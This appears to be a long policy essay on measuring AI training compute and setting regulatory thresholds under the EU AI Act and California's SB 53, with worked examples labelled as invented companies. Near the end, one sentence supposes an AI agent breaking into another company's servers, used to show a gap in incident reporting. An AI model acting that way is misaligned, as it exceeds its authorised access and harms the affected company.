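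The formula also omits some of the work of attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with earlier ones. The omitted work, as a fraction of the work the formula counts, is roughly the number of tokens in the text divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers the model uses to represent each token). For a model with a width of 16,384, it adds about 4% for texts of 8,192 tokens and about two-thirds for texts of 131,072 tokens.

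The guidelines are meant to restrict the formula to cases where this extra work is negligible, but their test compares text length with the number of parameters. Any model with a billion parameters passes easily, however long its texts are. The scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the guidelines cite for the formula, compares text length with the model's width.

### Counting from the chips

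The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieved. Companies usually log N × L in chip-hours.

Utilisation is the hardest of these for an outsider to find. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, had utilisation estimates for only 22 of the models in its analysis of compute growth. The European Commission assumed 50% when it estimated the compute of two unnamed models from their published chip-hours.

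A chip's advertised peak speed can also be misleading. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for its H100 chip with 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes a special pattern of zeros in the weights. Without that pattern, the peak is 989 trillion. The peak doubles with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. The Commission tells developers to count every operation equally whatever its precision, so the estimate for a run in 8-bit arithmetic should use the 8-bit peak.

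The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an industry body of large AI developers, also counts all precisions equally. It describes a rougher hardware method that multiplies chip-days by peak speed and leaves out utilisation. The Forum suggests using hardware figures for a first assessment and the more precise architecture method when the result is close to a threshold.

### Llama 3.1 405B, counted both ways

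Meta published unusually full figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model it released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's technical report gives the same total. The model card, a summary that developers publish alongside a model, lists 30.84 million H100 hours. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43% in different configurations, so 40% is a fair middle value:

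(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The second figure is 16% higher, likely in part because Meta measured utilisation while training was running, whereas chip-hours can include time lost to hardware failures and restarts. Meta reported effective training time of a little over 90%. Subtracting a tenth of the hours lowers the hardware figure to about 4.0 × 10^25, and adding 4% for attention raises the architecture figure to about 3.9 × 10^25. This match is closer than the data justify, since the chip-hours may also include some post-training.

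The gap has no legal effect here, because both figures lie between the European and American thresholds. Cruder hardware counts give 5.5 × 10^25 at the Commission's assumed 50% utilisation and 1.1 × 10^26 with no allowance for utilisation. The second figure would put Llama over the American threshold.

In a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures. They point out that no standard method exists for measuring training compute across different architectures and ways of training. The Commission did not adopt the recommendation and lets developers choose either method.

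### What counts under the EU's rules

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. One of the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, says this includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines set a broader rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Training done after release also counts, because the Commission treats later versions from the same developer as the same model.

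Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. If the data is not publicly accessible, the developer counts the operations used to generate all of it, including any samples it discards. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the operations for all 100. The developer doesn't count operations used to generate publicly accessible data, because it may be impossible to tell that data apart from other public text.

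A developer who merges models by combining their weights, for instance by averaging them, adds up the compute used to produce every set of weights. The total for a model that starts from existing weights instead of random ones also includes the compute used to produce those existing weights.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The guidelines do not mention rollouts, but they contribute to the model's capabilities, and the rule on rejected samples suggests that failed rollouts count too.

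Developers can leave evaluations and red teaming out of the count, so testing a model more thoroughly cannot push it over the threshold. They can also leave out the training of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and recomputation, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again.

Whether a failed run counts is less clear. The guidelines exclude compute that improves the model only through lessons people learn, such as exploratory research, so an abandoned run would normally be excluded. But if engineers restart from a saved copy of its weights, the compute used to produce that copy counts because it contributed to the final model.

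The Commission uses a narrower definition of training compute for the 10^23 FLOP threshold, which it treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Under this definition, developers count only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights, which excludes generating synthetic data.

An estimate may be off by up to 30% of the reported figure, as long as it reflects the developer's best judgement and the developer documents its assumptions. A company that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25 and still have followed the guidelines. The Frontier Model Forum is stricter, accepting simplifications, such as ignoring the routers in mixture-of-experts models, only if together they change the total by less than 5%.

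The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base enforcement on the guidelines. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation, but none of the changes listed in the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) concerns how to count compute. Further changes are possible because the Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

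### California's one sentence

SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", so it includes arithmetic that chips do on whole numbers, while the EU's text refers only to floating-point operations. The SB 53 count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer.

This sentence settles the treatment of post-training, which Executive Order 14110 had left unclear. It doesn't mention synthetic data, abandoned runs, merged models or distillation, and the statute gives no margin of error. Rollouts probably count as part of reinforcement learning. A developer could argue that generating data before the original run is not part of that run, and nothing in the text clearly refutes this.

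### An invented run

Alder, an invented company, is building a mixture-of-experts model with 150 billion active parameters. It pre-trains the model on 10 trillion tokens. Of these, 2 trillion are private synthetic text from an earlier Alder model of the same size, and Alder keeps everything that model generates. In reinforcement learning, the new model generates another 5 trillion tokens of rollouts and trains on all of them. Each rollout token takes 2 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on.

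| Stage | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic text | 2 × 150 billion × 2 trillion | 0.6 × 10^24 | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Pre-training | 6 × 150 billion × 10 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 × 150 billion × 5 trillion | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1.56 × 10^25 |

Alder finishes pre-training just under the EU threshold and crosses it after about 0.33 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, roughly 7% of the way through that stage. If Alder planned the reinforcement learning from the start, it could have foreseen the crossing. This matters because the EU's filing deadline depends on when a developer knows it will cross. The model is far below SB 53's threshold on any reading of that law.

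The result depends on how much of its synthetic text Alder discards. If it had generated 10 trillion synthetic tokens and kept the best 2 trillion, generation would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 0.6 × 10^24. The total would have reached 1.2 × 10^25 by the end of pre-training, even though the model trained on the same amount of text.

If Alder uses the hardware method, it should also estimate each stage separately. Chips often run at much lower utilisation when generating text than when training, because they spend more time waiting for data from memory. If Alder applied a training utilisation of 40% to rollouts that ran at 10%, it would count four times as many operations as the chips performed.

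### Disputes over what to include

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a broader count than either the Commission or the Forum does. Its first principle is to count all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system, including compute for steps that were not strictly necessary. It argues that narrow definitions let developers leave out large parts of their work.

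| Use of compute | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data | Counts, with rejects | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Abandoned versions | Excluded if only people learned from them | Excluded | Count |
| Recomputation to save memory | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
| Training a teacher for distillation | Excluded | Not mentioned | Counts |
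| Safety testing | Excluded | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Training a model to refuse criminal requests | Counts | Not mentioned | Excluded if it adds no capability |

These choices determine whether Alder's model crosses the EU threshold before reinforcement learning or only during it. Suppose Alder also abandoned an early version after 3 × 10^24 FLOP, used full recomputation throughout, and used 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train the model that wrote its synthetic text. Full recomputation repeats the forward pass, so training takes 8 operations per parameter for each token instead of 6. Each row below makes one change to the Commission's count.

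| Method | Before reinforcement learning | After it |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's rules | 9.6 × 10^24 | 1.56 × 10^25 |
| Weight updates only | 9.0 × 10^24 | 1.35 × 10^25 |
| Also count recomputation | 1.26 × 10^25 | 2.01 × 10^25 |
| Also count the abandoned version | 1.26 × 10^25 | 1.86 × 10^25 |
| Also count the teacher's training | 4.96 × 10^25 | 5.56 × 10^25 |
| Chip-time at peak speed, if real utilisation was 40% | 2.4 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |

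The Forum has a reasonable case for leaving out recomputation, which repeats calculations to save memory and doesn't make the model more capable. Its argument for leaving out abandoned versions is similar, since nothing from their weights reaches the final model. If compute is supposed to indicate capability, including either makes it a worse indicator. Casper and colleagues are more concerned about gaming. A regulator that shares this concern could require developers to list these operations without adding them to the total.

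Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument on distillation. A student model learns from its teacher's outputs, so the compute that trained the teacher contributes to what the student can do. They cite the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, which left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that was one of its teachers. The Commission's draft guidelines counted the compute used to train teachers, according to Casper and colleagues, but the final version excludes it. Under the final rules, Alder would still have to count the operations its teacher used to write the synthetic text, so the teacher adds 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 4.06 × 10^25.

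If regulators counted all of the teacher's training compute, a very small model trained on a few outputs of a very large one would cross the threshold, however weak it was. As a compromise, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes that regulators allow for distillation and similar techniques reducing the compute a developer needs by a factor of up to about ten. A distilled model that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP of its own could then count as up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The adjustment is rough because the estimates of savings come from experiments that were not designed to measure them.

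A developer that trains on outputs bought from another company's closed model may not know how much compute went into that model. Casper and colleagues would let the developer estimate the amount from context and market prices. They would add a separate threshold for cost, since spending is easy to audit even if the compute is unknown. A cost threshold would also cover projects that pay people to write training data, which is expensive but uses no compute.

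Casper and colleagues leave the compute used to make free, open resources out of the count, because anyone can use these resources and their records are often poor. But a company could exploit this by publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as a free resource. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count the compute for anything the developer released recently, for instance in the six months before work on the new model began. The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data has no such time limit.

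Because developers can argue over almost any item, Casper and colleagues want an itemised report that auditors can check. For each activity, the developer would describe its purpose, show the calculation and justify any estimate or exemption. A regulator could then recalculate the total under a different rule. Such a report would be more useful than a single figure, especially in California, where the statute leaves many items open.

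Whichever items a regulator counts, a sum treats every operation as equally valuable. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that the sum of pre-training and post-training compute could become a steadily worse guide to capability. If post-training keeps producing more ability per operation, a model could stay far below a threshold and still exceed the abilities lawmakers had in mind when they set it. DeepSeek-R1 used about 20% of its compute for post-training, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite, while the usual share has been much smaller. A regulator could give post-training operations more weight, but it would first have to measure how much more they contribute, which would probably vary between developers.

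### When another company modifies the model

The Commission's guidelines have a separate rule for companies that continue training another developer's model. Such a company becomes the model's provider, with legal duties of its own, if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training on the same data takes more operations for a large model than for a small one.

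Suppose a second invented company, Birch, trains Alder's model further with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below 5.2 × 10^24, a third of Alder's 1.56 × 10^25, so Birch does not become a provider. If Birch used 6 × 10^24, it would become one, and it would also take on the heaviest duties because Alder's model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

If Birch doesn't know Alder's total and can't estimate it, Birch uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. Birch's 4 × 10^24 then exceeds the cutoff, so Alder can change Birch's legal position by keeping its own compute secret.

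The one-third rule also leaves a gap just above the EU threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.04 × 10^25, but the modification used only 30% as much compute as the original, so the modifier is not a provider. The original developer counts only work that it did or commissioned. On a plain reading, neither company has to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk on its own initiative.

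Some companies let customers fine-tune a model remotely without giving them the weights. The guidelines don't settle who counts as modifying the model in that case, but suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor.

The European Commission expects few modifications to reach a third of the original compute at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* recommended a lower threshold for the United States, with fine-tuning added to a model's total once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. It based that figure on evidence that fine-tuning with 14.4% of the original compute improves a language model's performance by about 2%, a statistically significant amount. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for fine-tuning a model it already covered.

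SB 53 has no such limit. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. If a company added 3 × 10^25 operations to another firm's open model of 8 × 10^25, the resulting model would have taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, but the company itself would have used less than a third of the threshold. Apparently, neither the company nor the firm that trained the original model would be a frontier developer.

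## Setting and revising the number

A threshold set too high misses models that could do serious harm, while one set too low makes the developers of harmless models do unnecessary paperwork and testing. Nobody knows how often either error happens at 10^25 or 10^26, because there is no list of dangerous models and the compute used to train them.

How much error lawmakers should accept depends on which duties the number triggers. As a hypothetical example, say a notification costs a developer $50,000 per model, mostly in legal advice, and a serious incident would cause $1 billion in damage. Covering one more model is then worth the money if the notification has at least a 1-in-20,000 chance of preventing such an incident. If the duty is instead a $5 million programme of tests and audits, the chance has to be at least 1 in 200. A legislature that attaches both duties to one number will probably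 set it too high for the first or too low for the second. The EU avoids part of this problem by starting lighter duties at around 10^23 and heavier ones at 10^25.

The authority also has to pay staff to read each filing. To budget for that, a government needs to know how many models a given threshold will cover.

### How many models to expect

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of released models above each threshold up to the end of 2028. It starts with all the compute available for AI work and divides it among models.

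Kumar and Manning had two conflicting figures for the growth of the total. Romeo Dean forecasts that it will grow 3.4-fold a year, as chips become more numerous and more efficient and a larger share of them goes to AI. The record of training runs from 2017 to 2023 suggests 6.3-fold. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the other, which yields 4.1-fold, and admit that this weighting is subjective.

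Kumar and Manning then assume that 40% of the total goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They also assume that the largest run of each year takes between 5% and 50% of this training compute. They divide the training compute among model sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 90% of it. A program then draws random models in each size band until the band's compute runs out. They ran this 1,000 times with varying assumptions to get a median and a 90% interval for each year.

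| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The table gives running totals. The median number of new models above 10^25 rises from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, so an office with just enough staff for 2025 would need about twice as many by 2028. A threshold of 10^25 covers about three times as many models as 10^26 at the end of 2026, but only about twice as many by the end of 2028.

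Kumar and Manning checked the method by running it on 2020 to 2023, and every true count fell inside the 90% interval. This is evidence for the forecast, though not the considerable evidence they call it, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years, and some of the intervals were very wide. For 2023, the method gave 36 to 128 models above 10^23, and the true number was 54.

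A better check on the forecast is the count Epoch AI published in April 2025, after the period used to fit it. Epoch had found about 30 released models above 10^25, six of them from the previous two months, and two above 10^26. At three new models a month, the number above 10^25 would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, which is above the median forecast but inside the interval. The count is now twenty months old and is based largely on outside estimates.

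The forecast also differs from the number of filings an authority would receive. For instance, it includes models available only in China and leaves out companies that modify someone else's model. Epoch's database lists only notable models, so it misses some obscure ones, though Kumar and Manning think it misses few near the frontier.

### A line that follows the largest run

Kumar and Manning also tried thresholds set relative to the largest training run so far. A regulator could note the size of the largest model at the start of each quarter, then cover every model trained in the next three months that is at least a tenth as large. The median forecast for this rule is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no trend. The 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. Raising the cutoff to about a third gives 6 to 8 models a year, and lowering it to about a thirtieth gives 20 to 24.

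A relative threshold would give an authority with a fixed budget a stable caseload, but a model doesn't become safer when somebody else trains a larger one. If it takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that gives real help with a biological weapon, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would stop covering new models of that size once the largest run passed 2 × 10^27. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. New abilities tend to appear first in the leading models, and defenders have had longer to prepare for older ones. This gives the second view some merit, but it is much less convincing for pathogens than for, say, phishing emails.

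A threshold set relative to the largest run also requires the regulator to know that run's size, which developers often keep secret. The regulator could publish the threshold each quarter, but that would reveal a competitor's training compute to everyone. Quarterly publication would let a developer know the threshold before starting a short run. Hooker's proposal to use a percentile of each year's models would not.

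### Adding a money test

Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small developers by adding a second condition to the compute threshold. An early example is California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047), which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have made a reasonable estimate of the cost themselves, using average cloud prices at the start of training.

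The second condition raised the real threshold above 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a run of that size costs about $70 million, so $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 would have met the compute test but not the cost test, and the rule would not have covered it. Since the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, the real threshold would have risen to about 2.9 × 10^26 after two years and 5.7 × 10^26 after four, without any amendment. The bill also adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation, which would have raised the threshold a little further. These figures depend on the price of chips. At $3 an hour instead of Heim and Koessler's $1.80, a 10^26 run would cost $117 million and the compute test would set the threshold, but only for about five months if prices fell at the same rate.

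A cost test spares small developers, but it did not address Newsom's objection that the bill ignored a model's actual risks, because the cost of a run is another measure of its size. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* agreed with Newsom on this point and suggested that lawmakers also consider risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint", meaning how widely people use it and what it affects (reported in Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*).

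SB 53, the law California passed instead, applies a test based on the company's revenue, not the cost of the run. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the revenue test was meant to spare smaller start-ups. By September the bill's sponsors had raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A developer must include its affiliates' revenue, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), so a rich company can't avoid the threshold by training its models in a subsidiary. New York also counts affiliates, but exempts some academic research at accredited colleges, whatever the size of the run, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

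The California Legislature (2025) warned in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

Other money tests catch companies that have investors but few customers. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists compute above 10^26 alongside a valuation over $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, and more than $500 million a year in either AI research spending or AI revenue. Kestrel, the invented start-up, spends $1.5 billion a year on research, which is three times the initiative's research figure.

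### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Better training methods reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, it takes 1 ÷ log10(g) years to fall tenfold. That is about 2.1 years if g is 3 and about 1.3 years if g is 6.

The best-known estimate of g comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold fall each year (1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). The sixfold case is just above this range.

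The table applies these rates to the 10^26 threshold that President Biden's order introduced in October 2023. The last column gives the number of operations a training run would need in December 2026 to match what 10^26 operations could achieve with 2023 methods.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Equivalent of 10^26 by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow end of the range) | 3.9 years | 1.6 × 10^25 |
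| 2.8-fold (central estimate) | 2.2 years | 4 × 10^24 |
| 5.3-fold (fast end of the range) | 1.4 years | 6 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 4 × 10^23 |

On the central estimate, a model with the abilities that the 2023 order was meant to cover could be trained with less than 10^25 operations, so even a new threshold of 10^25 would miss it. On the slow estimate, training that model would take just above 10^25 operations, and lowering the threshold to 10^25 would roughly restore the order's original coverage.

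The table is only a rough guide. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not how much they help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Their data stop in 2023, and the rate may have changed since. Some improvements also work much better in large models than in small ones, so a developer with little compute may not get the full benefit. No released model had reached 10^26 in 2023, so the officials who chose the number didn't know what such a model could do.

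The forecast of model counts is a reason to raise the number, because more models cross a fixed threshold as chips get cheaper. The trend in efficiency is a reason to lower it, because models below the threshold become more capable as methods improve. Which reason should prevail depends on the purpose of the rule. An authority that mainly wants early notice of abilities nobody has seen before can let the number rise with the frontier. An authority that wants to know about every model with some particular dangerous ability has to keep lowering the number, and can't do so forever. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take 10^23 by early 2030, about 6.3 years later. A university group can afford a run of that size, and a register that included all such groups would be enormous.

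### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

Estimates like those of Ho and colleagues describe how well models predict text, which depends mostly on pre-training. A growing share of models' abilities comes from later stages, where ability is less closely related to the number of operations.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt shared limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replies that loss is an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn, among other things, to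 solve science problems and write code.

A limit on loss would cure one fault of a compute threshold. When a better method produces a stronger pre-trained model from the same number of operations, the loss falls and the model reaches the limit sooner. But two models with the same loss can differ greatly after reinforcement learning, so the limit would miss those gains altogether. (Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text, or the figures wouldn't be comparable.)

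A compute threshold counts the operations used in reinforcement learning but does not measure how much they achieved. Suppose two companies each use 5 × 10^25 operations, and one uses half of them for reinforcement learning on hacking exercises while the other uses a twentieth for reinforcement learning on polite conversation. Both models count as the same size under the law. Much of the difference in ability comes from the quality of the exercises and of the software that marks the answers, and building those takes skilled work but little compute.

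Inference compute further weakens the link between training compute and capability, because it improves a model's performance after the training compute has been counted. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a certain problem on each attempt, and a program can recognise a correct solution. With fifty attempts, the chance of success rises to 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If the model has 100 billion active parameters and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, all fifty attempts take about 10^17 operations, a hundred-millionth of the compute used in a training run at the EU threshold.

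The method works only if someone can easily check the answers. Checking is easy for software meant to break into a computer, because it either gets in or fails, but hard for a new pathogen. Models that reason at length before answering get some of the same benefit without a separate checker, because training has taught them to use the extra steps well.

A training threshold cannot include this compute, because it depends on how people later use the model. A law could instead require disclosure about particular uses. Recommendations that Newsom released in November 2026 would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate their own AI research, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

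### The dispute over 10^25

In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI ability, according to the Chinese newswire 财联社 in *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026). If this is right, the American threshold no longer covers most new models from a leading developer.

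The figure comes from Anthropic, which did not explain how it counted. Narrow and broad counts of Alder's invented model differed by a factor of four, so a model that uses 4 × 10^25 operations on a narrow count could exceed 10^26 on a broad one. Anthropic also has an interest in the figure, because it is asking Congress for a lower threshold. But a lower threshold would bring more of its own models under the law, and a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to volunteer that its products fall outside it.

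Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10^25 operations, combined with a test of revenue or spending, as part of a wider draft bill. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized this threshold on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that it is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 operations used to train the leading models. He argued that rules meant for advanced AI would therefore reach small companies and independent developers, giving an advantage to rich laboratories, which could absorb the costs more easily.

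Both sides' figures can be right, because some developers may well be training at 10^27 while most Claude models stay below 10^26. But if a model below 10^26 can advance the frontier, at least some leading models are less than ten times above the proposed line, which weakens Sacks's hundredfold comparison. A relative threshold could also miss such models. If the largest run is at 10^27, a rule covering every run within a factor of ten of it would start at 10^26 and miss the same Claude models as the present rule.

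Sacks's objection is fair against 10^25 on its own. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for such a run cost around $7 million, which plenty of start-ups can afford. But EconoTimes' account of his remarks doesn't mention the money test, and that test makes a large difference. The table below assumes, for illustration, that the test requires either $500 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending.

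| Invented developer | 10^26 alone | 10^25 alone | 10^25 and the money test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company with revenue of $5 billion, run of 6 × 10^25 | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up with revenue of $15 million and research spending of $60 million, run of 2 × 10^25 | Missed | Covered | Exempt |
| Kestrel, with revenue of $40 million and research spending of $1.5 billion, run of 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
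| Helix, a small biology company, run of 5 × 10^22 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The money test exempts the start-up in the second row, which is the kind of firm Sacks has in mind. Only companies with a great deal of money would pay the direct cost of compliance, whereas Sacks predicts that those companies would gain an advantage. So the test addresses most of the objection as EconoTimes reports it.

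Some of the concern about smaller companies remains valid. A small firm that builds its products on a large developer's model could be affected indirectly, through higher prices or later releases. A growing company would take on all the duties at once in the year it crossed the line, unless the law phased them in. The start-up would also be covered if Congress wrote the tests as alternatives rather than requiring both, or dropped the money test in a later amendment.

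A stronger criticism of the joint test is that it exempts a dangerous model if its developer is small. If the start-up's model were very good at breaking into computers, the lower compute threshold would do nothing about it. Compared with SB 53, the proposal mainly adds moderate-sized models from rich companies. Anthropic's disclosure is evidence that this group has become important.

McCandlish also says a California review found that the 10^26 line left incidents outside the law. He probably means *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state released on 18 November. The summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) doesn't list a new compute threshold among the report's main proposals, but it does call for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", which could make the 10^26 line less important.

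Several of SB 53's categories of reportable incident refer to a "frontier model", so if a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, does the same thing as a larger one, nobody has to report it. A lower threshold would close that gap but not others. As the National Law Review describes the law, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. An AI agent that broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody might go unreported at any threshold. Before changing the number, lawmakers should check whether compute was the reason each incident was missed.

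### Who can change the number

Since any number goes out of date, a law should say who may revise it. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to take account of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the new number becomes law. Kumar and Manning point out that the Commission can raise or lower the figure. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the figure to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without a parliamentary vote.

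By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists what it should consider: technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards. The department can't change the definitions itself. SB 53 passed in September 2025 and took effect the following January. On the same timetable, a change recommended at the start of 2027 would apply from January 2028, when the 10^26 figure would be more than four years old. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it would drop by two-thirds during 2027 alone.

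The Legislature considered a faster method in the July 2025 version of SB 53, which would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. The bill's authors removed this power to address opposition, according to the September analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

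As a compromise, California's SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute figures but not the cost conditions, which stayed in the statute. The Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figures by regulation from 2027 and been required to update them every year. However low it set them, the law would not have covered a run that cost less than $100 million. If the agency missed the deadline for its first regulation, the original definition would have stayed in force until it acted.

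| Law or bill | Who can change the compute figure | Main limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | Parliament or Council can object |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | The government, by decree | None in the compute clause itself |
| California, SB 53 | The Legislature, after annual advice | A full legislative vote |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, every year | Cost conditions fixed in the statute |

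People who distrust an agency worry about letting it change the threshold. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the newsletter writer thezvi describes an early analysis of the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that Congress was still rewriting in November. The analyst accepted that the bill would not kill open-source AI, but still judged it awful because the regulator could move the thresholds. In the version thezvi discusses, full licensing applied only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. He replies that a law can't both deal with catastrophic risks and guarantee that nobody will ever restrict an open model. This is a reasonable answer to a demand for an absolute guarantee, but the worry has some basis. Without a vote, an official with this power can bring hundreds of new developers under the law by lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^24, or exempt everybody by raising it to 10^28.

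A statute could avoid discretion by lowering the number on a fixed schedule, but estimates of algorithmic progress aren't precise enough for that. Over four years, the central estimate implies a 64-fold fall in the compute needed for a given ability, with an interval from 11-fold to nearly 800-fold. A schedule based on the central estimate could therefore set the number six times too low or twelve times too high, and the legislature would have to correct it.

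Limits on the agency's discretion look more practical. A legislature could let an agency raise or lower the threshold by at most a factor of ten, require it to publish its reasons, and keep a financial test in the statute to protect small firms. If the threshold misses a single model, the Commission can designate that model individually without changing other developers' duties, but only after somebody has noticed it.

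## Notifying an authority of a run or model

A developer that crosses a compute threshold must notify an authority. The rules must specify when it files, how much it discloses and who else may read the filing. The American federal scheme was based on a defence statute and ran from October 2023 to January 2025. The European scheme has applied since August 2025.

### The American order of 2023

Congress had passed no law on large AI models, so President Biden based the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law. The Act lets a president demand reports from companies and inspect their records and premises, for instance to study whether American industry can support the national defence.

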